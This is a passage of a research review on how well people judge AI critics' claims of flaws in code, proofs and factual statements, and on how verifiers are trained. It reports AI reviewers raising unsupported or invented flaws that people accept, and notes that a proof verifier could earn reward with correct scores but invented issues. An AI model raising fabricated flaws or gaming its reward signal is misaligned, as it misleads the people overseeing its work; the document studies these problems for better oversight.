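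The models rejected more correct programs when they were asked for more than a verdict. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs when it only had to say yes or no, and 73% when it also had to explain and fix any flaw. On another set, the rejection rate rose from 36% to 88%.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs. In 48%, the model made a broad claim that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show the supposed error. In another 14%, it invented a requirement, which a judge can check by rereading the requirements. When a broad claim comes without such an input, the judge may have to work through the whole program.

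In November 2026, Farrag repeated the experiment in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* with six newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. He also checked whether the programs labelled correct really were. The original software defined tests for one of the three sets but never ran them, so every program that loaded had passed. He first removed programs whose labels disagreed with stronger tests, then compared the disputed ones with their written requirements.

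| Share of "correct" programs that models rejected | Yes or no only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Five older models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, after stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, after checking the requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The newer models are evidently less prone to false flags, although some of their settings also differed. Bad labels can't explain the fall from 60.7% to 20.3%, because both figures use the same labels, but they do explain much of what remained. After Farrag corrected the labels, the rate fell from 16.0% to 5.9%. The 5.9% may be slightly too low, because he looked hardest for flaws in programs that a model had rejected. Flawed programs that every model accepted still count as correct if nobody noticed the flaw. The figures after the stronger tests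 also include Java programs, unlike the rows above them.

Even after the stronger tests, 135 programs that models had rejected were still labelled correct. Of these, 77 were flawed and 29 were ambiguous. Only 23 had no flaw that a search could find, and the remaining 6 kept an earlier classification. A judge scored against these labels would have been marked wrong for accepting the models' flags on the 77 flawed programs, even though the judge would often have been right.

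A model can reject a flawed program for the wrong reason. Farrag checked 39 of the flawed programs and found that, for 29 of them, at least one model that rejected the program had named its flaw.

In this test, models also approved only about 1% of the buggy programs. When they correctly rejected one, their suggested fix passed the tests 93% of the time. An AI judge found that 99.5% of their explanations identified the planted bug.

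Even a low rate of false flags can produce more false flags than true ones when flaws are rare. If 10 out of 100 programs are buggy, the rates with explanations and fixes imply that models will reject about 10 buggy programs and 5 correct ones, so about 65% of the rejected programs are buggy. If only one program in 100 is buggy, the same rates imply that models will reject that one and about 6 correct ones, so only about 15% of the rejected programs are buggy. A critic may therefore raise mostly false flags on mature software that people have already checked thoroughly.

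Accepting a false bug report can also damage the program. Farrag ran 121 fixes that models had proposed for programs with no known flaw, and 29% either failed the tests or didn't run.

These were short programs with clear requirements. Rates vary widely elsewhere. Farrag cites a 2026 test in which twelve models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct hardware designs. Comments on real projects are also harder to classify. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo review changes to open-source software that people had already reviewed. It raised only 10% of the issues the human reviewers had raised, along with 1,189 others. The researchers read 292 of these additional issues and considered about 40% meaningful. The rest weren't necessarily false, since a comment can be accurate but irrelevant to the change.

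### What developers think of automatic comments

Companies that use automatic reviewers have records of how developers respond, and these are much easier to collect than experts' verdicts. An automatic reviewer at the software company Atlassian writes more than 40,000 comments a month. In *HalluJudge*, Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026) had software-engineering researchers check 143 comments that this reviewer produced with three different models. In 32 of them (22%), at least one claim had no support in the code change under review.

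In one example, a programmer changes how a program requests a user's details so that it no longer waits for the reply before continuing. The automatic reviewer warns of SQL injection, but the change contains no database command. A developer who knows that SQL injection is dangerous and common might well accept the warning.

An "unsupported" warning could still be true. The changed code requests the user's details from another part of the program, which could conceivably contain the vulnerability. To find out whether the warning was false, and not just unfounded, a developer would have to follow the request into other files. Comments also sometimes describe a change accurately but wrongly call it a flaw.

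If 22% of the comments were false and Atlassian's developers judged them as accurately as the programmers in the previous experiment judged assertions, they would accept 74% of the true comments and 51% of the false ones. This would raise the share of comments that were true from 78% to 84%, but it would also discard 26% of the true ones. Developers who know their own code may do better, but a judge this weak adds little to a fairly precise critic.

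Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also used AI models to classify 557 comments as supported or unsupported. Developers had marked each comment with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Depending on the model and its instructions, 67% to 72% of the comments classified as supported had a thumbs-up, barely more than the 66% among all the comments. The models classified 35% to 47% of the thumbs-up comments as unsupported.

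Developers may have approved many unsupported comments, or the models may have misclassified the comments. The best combination of model and instructions made some mistakes, scoring 0.85 on the F1 measure against the human researchers' verdicts. Either way, a developer's thumbs-up is weak evidence that a comment is true.

Developers judge review comments partly by whether they are useful. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose et al., 2025) describes how nine experienced Ericsson developers tried an automatic reviewer for fifteen days. When asked what was lacking in unsatisfactory reviews, four said that the tool sometimes just explained the code, three said that it concentrated on irrelevant areas, and only two said that it was factually wrong. Seven of the nine therefore had complaints that could apply to true comments. The tool used models from the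 Llama 2 family, which are far weaker than current ones, so the proportions may have changed. But whenever a rating combines usefulness with truth, a true comment can still be rated poorly.

People can prefer help that they are poorly placed to check. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) watched ten employees of the Swedish company WirelessCar review two code changes. In one review, an AI assistant gave them a summary and possible concerns at the start. In the other, it only answered their questions. They generally preferred to have the AI's review first, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Reviewers need the most help with those changes, but they also know the least about what the code should do, so they are least likely to notice a false flag. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so we don't know whether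 the employees missed any false flags.

### Reports that come with a reproduction

Reviewers see flags about code they are already reading. The people who maintain a program also receive bug reports from strangers, including reports of security vulnerabilities. Some reports only describe the problem. Others include a reproduction, which is a set of steps or a short program that makes the failure happen on the maintainer's own computer. A reproduction is a witness because the maintainer can try it and see whether the failure occurs, instead of having to judge the claim from a description alone.

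The SQL injection warning at Atlassian is a typical prose report. It names a serious and familiar kind of flaw, explains the danger correctly in general terms and recommends a standard remedy. It contains nothing that can be run, so someone has to trace the user's details through the program to reject it with certainty.

Farrag gives an example at the other extreme. Claude Haiku 5.5 reviewed a function that should find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It reported that, given 35 and 21, the function calls itself with 14 and 21, then with 14 and 21 again. A reader can confirm this by following two steps. Because the inputs stay the same from then on, the function never reaches an answer. Someone who doesn't trust their own reading can run it on 35 and 21.

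Running code can also settle disputes when the critic hasn't supplied a failing input. Jin and Chen proposed a filter that runs the original program and a version with the critic's suggested fix on the same tests and on additional inputs generated by a model. If the two versions always behave the same way, the fix hasn't corrected anything, and the filter dismisses the flag. It also dismisses the flag if the fixed version fails where the original succeeds.

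Farrag applied this filter to 195 cases in which models had rejected Python programs labelled correct. It dismissed 62 of the rejections. In 82 others, the original and the fix gave different results for some input, which the rejection had not supplied. Farrag found that the requirements allowed 64 of these inputs. The fix gave the right result for 57 of them and the original for 2. So most of the rejections that led to a concrete disagreement were correct, despite the labels. The filter also wrongly dismissed 11 correct rejections from more than 2,000 reviews of buggy programs.

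Running a program is more informative on some inputs than on others. Farrag also showed the models the results of running each program on the examples in its requirements, which reduced the rate at which they rejected supposedly correct programs by only 1.5 percentage points. Programmers usually make sure their code handles those examples, so a flag is more likely to concern some other input. Similarly, a maintainer who closes a bug report because the standard tests pass has learned little about whether the bug is real.

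A working reproduction shows what the program does, but people can still disagree about whether that is a flaw. In 22 of the programs that Farrag found to be flawed, the only fault appeared with numbers at the limit of what the computer could represent. In the 29 ambiguous cases, the requirements didn't make clear whether the program was flawed. The reproduction in a security report may likewise work only for someone who already controls the computer and could do the same damage without the supposed vulnerability. The maintainer then has to judge the report's assumptions, which no test can check.

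A project could refuse reports that lack a reproduction. This would move work from the maintainers, who have to judge every report, to the people who submit them. It would also stop people from submitting plausible prose reports that take almost no effort to produce. However, the project would lose some true reports from people who have noticed a flaw but can't trigger it.

It would also exclude flaws that running the program doesn't reveal. The registration code in the experiment by Braz and colleagues stored passwords with MD5 and worked as its author intended, so a test of the registration page would have passed every time. Someone judging a claim that MD5 is unsafe needs published evidence about MD5 and has to decide whether to trust it.

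## Mathematical proofs and research papers

A judge can't test an ordinary written proof by running it, so they have to reason about any step they doubt. Students do this poorly even when the proof is a few lines long. Professional mathematicians do better, but in one experiment most of those who had accepted a proof still accepted it after seeing a specific objection.

### Students checking four short arguments

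*Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (Selden and Selden, 2003) describes interviews with eight undergraduates near the start of a course on writing proofs. Each read four arguments by earlier students that if the square of a positive whole number is a multiple of 3, then so is the number. Only one argument was a valid proof. The interviewer, who also taught the course, asked the students about their reasoning but never told them which arguments were proofs. When judging whether an argument was a proof, they could answer "unsure" at first but not at the end.

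| | First verdict | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the valid proof | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Rejected the argument with many errors | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Rejected the argument with a missing step | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Rejected the argument for the converse | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Correct verdicts overall | 15 of 32 | 26 of 32 |

One argument proved the converse of the theorem. It assumed that n was a multiple of 3 and showed that n² was too. One student read it aloud and called it a proof. After several questions from the interviewer and half a minute of silence, she changed her mind, and she later noticed that the argument started from the wrong assumption. Selden and Selden attribute most of the students' improvement to this kind of further reflection. They had no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of the questions from that of reading the arguments twice.

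In the argument with many errors, one line contained four mistakes, and most students spent a long time on it. Those mistakes didn't affect whether the argument worked, because the next line only repeated something it had already assumed. The argument failed because it never established that n was a multiple of 3. A critic who flagged the four mistakes would have been right about each one, but could still have misled someone judging the whole proof, because none of them was the reason it was invalid.

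People can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reasons. Weber (2008) recounts a 2005 experiment by Alcock and Weber in which six of 13 students rejected a flawed proof, but only two for a sound reason. The proof's last line was true but didn't follow from the earlier ones. When Alcock and Weber asked the students to consider whether it followed, ten rejected the proof. This comes close to comparing D with H, since the question gave the flaw's location and hinted at its type. However, Alcock and Weber didn't ask the same question about a sound line, and merely asking whether a line follows may suggest that it doesn't.

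### Mathematicians who saw an objection

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, 2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether an undergraduate calculus proof was valid. According to Hanna and Larvor (*As Thurston Says?*), the proof derived the formula for the integral of 1/x by making substitutions and taking limits. Eighty of the mathematicians called it invalid and 29 called it valid. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it, but they gave three different reasons.

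The mathematicians could then reconsider after seeing a reason others had given for rejecting the proof. Those who had accepted it usually didn't change their minds. If "usually" means more than half, at most 14 of the 29 did. The share rejecting the proof, which was the right verdict if the objection was correct, could therefore have risen from 73% to 86% at most.

The 29 were the people most inclined to accept the proof, and many of the other 80 would presumably have accepted the objection, so H wasn't necessarily below 50% for mathematicians in general. D is also uncertain, because people who rejected the proof for another reason hadn't found the flaw that the objection named. The experiment included no objection that everyone knew to be false, so it can't provide F.

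The mathematicians who kept their opinion may have understood the objection. Hanna and Larvor point out that a printed proof always has gaps and is more like instructions for constructing an argument. The 29 may have meant that they could turn these instructions into a valid argument themselves. They may also have read quickly and trusted the proof because they knew its conclusion was true. Inglis and colleagues found that applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof, and concluded that mathematicians don't share a single standard of validity.

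Such disagreement may be unusual. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that over 98% agreed about each of the three typical arguments, while 62% accepted a computer-assisted argument and 39% accepted a visual one. The mathematicians knew that colleagues might disagree about the last two. But research papers contain harder arguments, and Greiffenhagen notes that journal referees can disagree about whether a proof has substantial gaps.

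### A gap and a counterexample

Much depends on what the flag offers. The argument with a missing step in Selden and Selden's experiment goes roughly like this:

> Suppose n² is a multiple of 3. Then n × n = 3x for some whole number x. Therefore n is a multiple of 3.

A critic could correctly object that the text doesn't justify the last step. But many readers know that when a prime number divides a product, it must divide one of the factors. Since 3 is prime and both factors are n, they can complete the argument immediately. The omission is a real flaw only if the writer needed to state this fact. Selden and Selden reject the argument because filling the gap would amount to proving the theorem. In a research paper on another subject, readers would probably accept the same step without comment.

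If the argument used 4 instead of 3, it would claim that n must be a multiple of 4 whenever n² is. A critic can refute this with n = 6, because 6² is 36, which is 4 × 9, but 6 isn't a multiple of 4. The judge needs only two small calculations to check the counterexample, and no background knowledge could make the step valid.

In Selden and Selden's experience, two mathematicians who disagree about a gap in a proof will often go through the disputed passage together, adding detail until they either agree on the longer version or find a mistake they can't fix. This can work well, but they have to do the mathematics that the claim of a gap left out.

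A computer checks every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to decide whether a reader could fill a gap. This was how the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 was checked. People need to judge only whether the formal statement is the intended one.

### Training a model to judge flags

False claims of flaws caused a problem when the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write and check proofs in ordinary mathematical language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained another model to judge whether the claimed flaws were real.

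They began with 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs for them. Mathematical experts scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a *verifier*, a model that lists the issues in a proof and predicts the expert's score. Apart from a requirement about format, its reward was

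1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

If the expert gives a proof 0.5 because it omits a case, a verifier that predicts 0.5 gets the full reward of 1, even if it overlooks the omission and invents an algebra mistake instead. Because the reward depends only on the score, training could produce a critic that correctly identifies which proofs are flawed but gives the wrong reasons.

To prevent this, experts rated the verifier's analyses on whether the reported issues existed and whether they justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a *meta-verifier* to predict these ratings, then trained the verifier again with its reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating. An analysis with the right score but an invented issue would now earn little or nothing, provided the meta-verifier detected the invention.

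The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its predicted scores remained as accurate as before. But these ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it. Some of the increase could come from false issues that the meta-verifier accepted as real. Experts' ratings of new analyses from the verifier before and after this training would have been better evidence.

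As proofs became harder to check, Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each one several times and showed people the issues it reported. They concluded that reviewing reported issues is "easier than identifying issues from scratch". This observation comes from annotation work, not a controlled human experiment. They don't report how often people accepted real or invented issues, how long people took, or how well people did without the verifier. They add that models also need fewer examples to learn to review issues than to find them.

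The researchers then automated the process. The verifier analyses a proof many times. The meta-verifier makes several assessments of each analysis that reports an issue, and the majority decides whether the analysis is confirmed. Suppose three analyses give a proof the lowest score, 0, and the meta-verifier confirms two of them. If the procedure requires two confirmed analyses, the proof gets a 0. If it requires three, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert. A proof gets a 1 when no analysis contains a confirmed issue.

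This procedure replaced human annotation in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figures. The labels seem to have been at least good enough for training, since experts who graded the finished model's best proofs found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Still, a score of 1 means only that the models failed to find and confirm a flaw, and models with similar training may overlook the same flaws.

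### People as the final judges

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a method for comparing AI models on mathematics that people can't easily grade. An answer counts as correct if no other model can show that it contains an error. People have a small but formally decisive role in the method.

Eight models each wrote a question in 44 areas of mathematics, and the other models tried to answer it. The model that wrote the question could then criticise an answer, and the two models could debate the criticism for up to five turns each. Models that weren't involved voted on whether the criticism was right, and people ruled only when those models disagreed.

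Under the rules, judges assess a criticism separately from the answer, so a criticism fails if it names the wrong flaw, even when the answer is flawed. A critic can also object that an answer omits too much to be checked with reasonable effort, and the answer loses if judges agree. Judges don't have to decide whether an expert could fill the gap, because the writer is responsible for filling it.

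Models criticised about 620 answers. The model judges unanimously upheld 566 of these criticisms, rejected 10 and passed 44 to people. Including disputes about the questions themselves, people ruled on 61 claims in the main experiment and another 125 in earlier runs. These people all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science. They could use any tool, including language models, and skip questions they didn't feel competent to judge. A second person reviewed rulings made with low confidence. The work took about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour per claim.

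Marro and colleagues didn't measure how accurate these people were. Their definition of a verifier requires that it never uphold an invalid criticism, so they assume F is zero. The labelling screen also showed the model judges' verdicts and reasons, which could have influenced people.

The claims that reached people weren't necessarily the hardest. In a published example, an answer had confused two ways of measuring the size of an operator, and the model that wrote the answer admitted the mistake. GPT-3.5 wrote that this admission showed the criticism was valid, but voted against it. A person could settle that case fairly easily. False criticisms that every model judge accepted never reached people.

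When the researchers replaced the human judges with individual models, even weak ones, the ranking of the eight competitors hardly changed. They take this as evidence that weak judges can supervise stronger models. But people had decided only 44 of the 1,897 results used for the ranking, or about 2%, so replacing them couldn't have changed the ranking much.

### Planted errors in journal articles

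Peer reviewers also miss most of the errors that researchers plant in scientific papers. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) sent reviewers for the medical journal BMJ a paper with eight planted weaknesses. The reviewers commented on an average of two.

Schroter, Black and colleagues had 607 BMJ reviewers assess three papers, each with nine major planted errors (*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, 2008). The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper made little difference.

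These results put D at about 25% to 33%. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because a reviewer who has found enough reasons to reject a paper needn't list the rest. Neither experiment asked reviewers to judge claimed errors, so there is no H to compare with D.

### An audit of published AI papers

In *To Err Is Human* (December 2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues searched 2,500 papers from three leading AI research venues for objective mistakes only, such as wrong formulas, invalid proof steps and tables that contradict the text. One GPT-5 model listed possible mistakes in each paper. Another checked each one and removed those it considered false, which left an average of 4.7 per paper. It also marked any that might change the paper's results or seriously confuse readers.

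To find out how many flags were true, the audit's five researchers checked all 316 flags in 60 papers chosen at random from those with at least one potentially serious flag. They confirmed 263 of the flags, or 83%. The researchers, who work at Together AI, NEC Labs America, Rutgers University and Stanford University, knew the field, but they were also judging their own tool.

The 83% is the share of flags that people accepted. It equals the critic's precision only if people wrongly accepted as many flags as they wrongly rejected. If they had accepted 95% of the true flags and 50% of the false ones, for example, the critic's precision would have been about 74%.

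The flags varied greatly in how much work they took to judge. One was that a paper's text mentioned 500 optimisation steps while a table listed 1,000, which anyone could confirm. Another was that a dataset contained about 0.3 million pairs of items, not 30 million. The model had no search tool, so it must have relied on its training, and the judge had to consult another source. Only a reader who knew probability theory could have judged a third, which concerned a step that undermined three of a paper's four main theoretical results.

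In another case, a paper claimed that its method would always give different graphs (networks of points) different summaries. The model objected to a step in the proof, but this left open whether the claim itself was true, and the expert had to find a counterexample to show that it was false. One graph has two unconnected points labelled 0 and 2, and the other has two labelled 1 and 3. The method may replace 0 with 1, 1 with 0, 2 with 3 and 3 with 2, then collect the old and new labels. Both graphs end up with the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3, so their summaries are identical.

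Many of the false flags were easier to judge because they came from errors in converting the papers to text. The software sometimes dropped a symbol, turning a correct 1/√n into an incorrect 1/n. An expert who looked at the original page would see the square root. Bianchi and colleagues say they could usually recognise these conversion errors from the model's explanation. People may therefore have rejected false flags more accurately here than they would have if the critic's mistakes had been mathematical.

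To estimate how many errors the models missed, the researchers planted 90 errors in five papers they had helped write. They made three copies of each paper, put six different errors in each copy, and ran the models on every copy three times. On average, the models found 60% of the planted errors. They did best with mathematics, at 67%, and worst with references to the wrong equation, table or figure, at 54%.

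These figures suggest that papers contain more errors than the audit counted. If 83% of the 4.7 flags per paper are true, and those make up 60% of all errors, the average paper has about 6.5 errors. This is a rough estimate, because the 60 papers were chosen for having a potentially serious flag, and the planted errors may have been easier or harder to find than natural ones.

The experts found it harder to agree on how serious a mistake was. Of the 263 mistakes they confirmed, they labeled 86 serious and the model labeled 76 serious, but only 62 were labeled serious by both. A correctly flagged mistake can also come with a wrong correction. The experts approved 157 of the 207 corrections that the models suggested for confirmed mistakes.

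### Papers with errors their authors admitted

Authors sometimes withdraw a paper and name the error responsible, which gives researchers a real flaw to test with instead of a planted one. In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) tested models from early 2025 on 245 such papers, about half of them in mathematics. Each model could report up to five problems per paper. The best model, OpenAI's o3, identified the admitted error in about half of the papers.

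An author's admission of one flaw doesn't show whether a model's other flags are correct. Zhang and Abernethy had two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, judge the flags o3 had raised. On average per paper, Gemini accepted 55% of the flags and o3 accepted 37%, but only 30% were accepted by both. Estimates of a critic's precision can thus depend heavily on the judge.

The two judges differed even when they only had to match flags to the author's description of the error. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that o3 had found the error in 80% of papers, while o3 judged that it had done so in 50%. In one case, the author had reported an error in equation 13, and a model had flagged an equation without a number. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged it "extremely likely" that they were the same equation.

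## Fact-checking

To judge a critic's objection to a factual claim, a judge usually has to consult a source, whereas running a program can show what it does and a counterexample can refute a theorem. How much work this takes depends on what the critic provides. If the critic names a source, the judge has to find the relevant part and read it. If the critic quotes a passage, the judge can compare it with the claim. If the critic only explains in its own words why the claim is wrong, the judge has to trust the explanation or research the claim from scratch.

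Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, give an example of the danger of trusting an explanation. They asked ChatGPT about the claim that Joe Torre, who managed the New York Yankees baseball team, ranks third of all time with 2,326 wins as a manager. ChatGPT wrote that, according to Wikipedia, he ranks fifth when they asked it to argue that the claim was false, and third when they asked it to argue that the claim was true.

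Torre ranks fifth, but a reader can't tell this from the two explanations because they are equally fluent and cite the same source. A sentence copied from Wikipedia that ranks him fifth would settle the matter. The judge could compare it directly with the claim, and anyone who suspected that ChatGPT had invented it could look it up.

### When the explanation is wrong

Si and colleagues asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements that will fool other players, and half were false. Each person judged 20 claims. The workers were split into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims, and three others also saw ten Wikipedia passages per claim, an explanation by ChatGPT, or both. The fifth group saw two explanations, one for each side, like those about Torre.

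ChatGPT was given the same passages before it wrote its explanations. Its single explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people were right when that verdict was right and when it was wrong. The claims are divided the same way for every group, including those who never saw the verdict.

| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
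|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with an explanation, 73% with passages and 59% with neither. They took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than chance, though they spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many said that an explanation had convinced them because it quoted the passages, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong, so a quotation is poor evidence unless the reader checks it.

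The 35% doesn't translate directly into a rate of false-flag acceptance (F), because it combines cases where ChatGPT called a true claim false (a false flag) with cases where it called a false claim true (a missed flaw).

When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. One true claim, worded oddly on purpose, was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave was in the Bronx. Someone judging this explanation could reject it without checking any other source. Better models probably contradict themselves less often, which would leave people with one less clue that an explanation is wrong.

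A better model would also change which kind of help gives the highest overall accuracy. If people reacted as they did in this experiment, explanations would beat passages whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. If the model were right 95% of the time, people would score about 84% with explanations and 78% with passages. However, someone who copied the model's answers would score 95%, and people who read its explanations would still repeat about two-thirds of its errors.

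### False labels on true news

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that allows a closer look at false flags. In it, 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. About half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. Some participants also saw ChatGPT's opinion of every headline.

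ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It called four of the true headlines false, recognised three as true and was unsure about 13. Its recall was therefore 90% and its precision 82%, since 18 of the 22 headlines it called false were in fact false. Yet people who saw its opinions were no better at telling true headlines from false ones than people who saw only the headlines.

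People who saw ChatGPT's label were about 13 percentage points less likely to believe the four true headlines it called false. DeVerna and colleagues report that the labels did not significantly reduce belief in the 18 headlines it correctly called false, perhaps because people already doubted most of those. Belief in the two false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about rose by 9 points, so some readers may have taken its uncertainty as reassurance. The 13-point and 9-point effects are based on only four and two headlines, so they could depend heavily on the particular stories.

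Fact checks written by people worked much better. They increased the gap between belief in true headlines and belief in false ones by 18 points, mainly because people believed more of the true headlines. But the human fact checks were always right and began by stating plainly whether the headline was true, whereas ChatGPT was unsure about 15 of the 40 headlines. The researchers also collected the data on human fact checks a year later. So the result doesn't show that people would distrust an equally clear and accurate fact check from an AI.

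Both experiments used versions of ChatGPT from 2023, so their figures for the AI's accuracy are out of date. ChatGPT couldn't search for recent news when DeVerna and colleagues questioned it, which probably explains much of its uncertainty about true headlines. A current model with a search engine should make far fewer mistakes. It is less clear how people would respond to the remaining mistakes, since they might trust a model more because it is usually right.

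### Evidence without a verdict

In 2025, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI system that fact-checks sentences by searching the web. It breaks a sentence into separate claims, looks for evidence about each, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. The system was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, compared with 75.1% for an average person working alone.

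The researchers wanted people to concentrate on the sentences where the AI was weakest. They measured the AI's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and taking the share of runs that agreed on the verdict. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and people working without help did better.

They then compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, using separate groups of about 72 people. The only form that significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences was showing people the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. When the hidden verdict was right, people who saw this evidence scored 79%, compared with 71% for people without help. When it was wrong, the scores were 64% and 61.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

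People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, reaching 86% accuracy. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. Adding a confidence score didn't prevent this, though the scores were fairly accurate and the instructions warned that verdicts could be wrong. People also relied too much on the AI when they saw only its verdict and a confidence score.

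Search results alone made no significant difference, so the benefit seems to have come from the selected quotations. People didn't have to search through pages to find them, and could still draw their own conclusions. Si and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw only the passages scored 54%, while those who also saw its explanation scored 43%.

This was a hard test for verdicts, because the AI was wrong about 40% of these sentences. On the other sentences, following its verdict would usually have been right. Jain and colleagues also classified the AI as right or wrong by its final verdict, but it may sometimes have found good evidence and drawn the wrong conclusion. In those cases, people who saw only the quotations could have been using good evidence even though the AI was classified as wrong.

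Accuracy was highest when the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote among people decided the rest. This combination was right 89.3% of the time when people had no help and 91.3% when they saw the selected evidence, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

In a later round, participants from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them significantly on the hardest sentences. The full output, with reasoning, verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate than they were alone. Assistance that helps beginners may therefore be useless or harmful to the experienced judges a company would want for important decisions.

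### Research that increases confidence in wrong answers

Letting people do their own research can fail to prevent over-reliance on an AI if they don't know what would count against it. In the main experiment of *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation involving Lojban. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read an answer by GPT-4, revised their estimate, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI, and gave a final estimate.

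GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Half of them also saw questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research. That half answered correctly 73% of the time and the other half 74%, so neither group did better than someone who copied all of GPT-4's answers.

On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers, so the research had some value. But participants often treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the answer. One person who accepted a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

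Failing to find evidence against an answer supports it, but only weakly if the searcher would probably have missed such evidence anyway. Suppose 75% of a model's answers are right and a non-expert researching them catches one in five of the wrong ones. An answer in which the non-expert finds no error is then right about 79% of the time, up from 75%.

GPT-4's research questions might have helped people look in the right places. But for the answers GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer, and only 55% of those it had marked as high priority. Many of the questions would also have taken a long time to research properly.

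Participants in this experiment judged answers without being told that a particular statement was wrong or shown evidence against it, so they had to find the flaw themselves. The experiment therefore can't provide H or F, and it doesn't show that people would reject a true flag about the same answer. It does suggest how people could still believe a false flag after researching it. Someone who believes a flag at first might also treat a lack of contrary evidence as support for it.

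Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from Anthropic's 2022 work on scalable oversight, in which people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. The reanalysis casts doubt on this result as evidence that people can judge a model's claims well. On a set of factual questions, participants did best when they sent the model no messages, and they sent more messages on average when they got the answer wrong (5.6) than when they got it right (4.5).

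This pattern would make sense if many people answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest. They would score 55% alone. If the model is right 70% of the time, including on the questions they don't know, they could score 82% by copying its answers instead of guessing. They would beat the model without finding any mistakes in its reasoning, but the advantage would disappear once the model could correctly answer every question they know.

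The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since people may also have sent more messages about harder questions. The pattern did not appear for questions about long stories, which participants had only five minutes to answer. They couldn't have known those answers beforehand, so the strategy would have helped little. At least for the factual questions, though, copying could account for part of the improvement that seemed to come from careful judgement.

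### Contradictions in Wikipedia

Checking Wikipedia for contradictions is a more direct example of people judging flags. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built a system called CLAIRE that takes a fact from one article and searches the others for passages that conflict with it. A person then decides whether the conflict is real.

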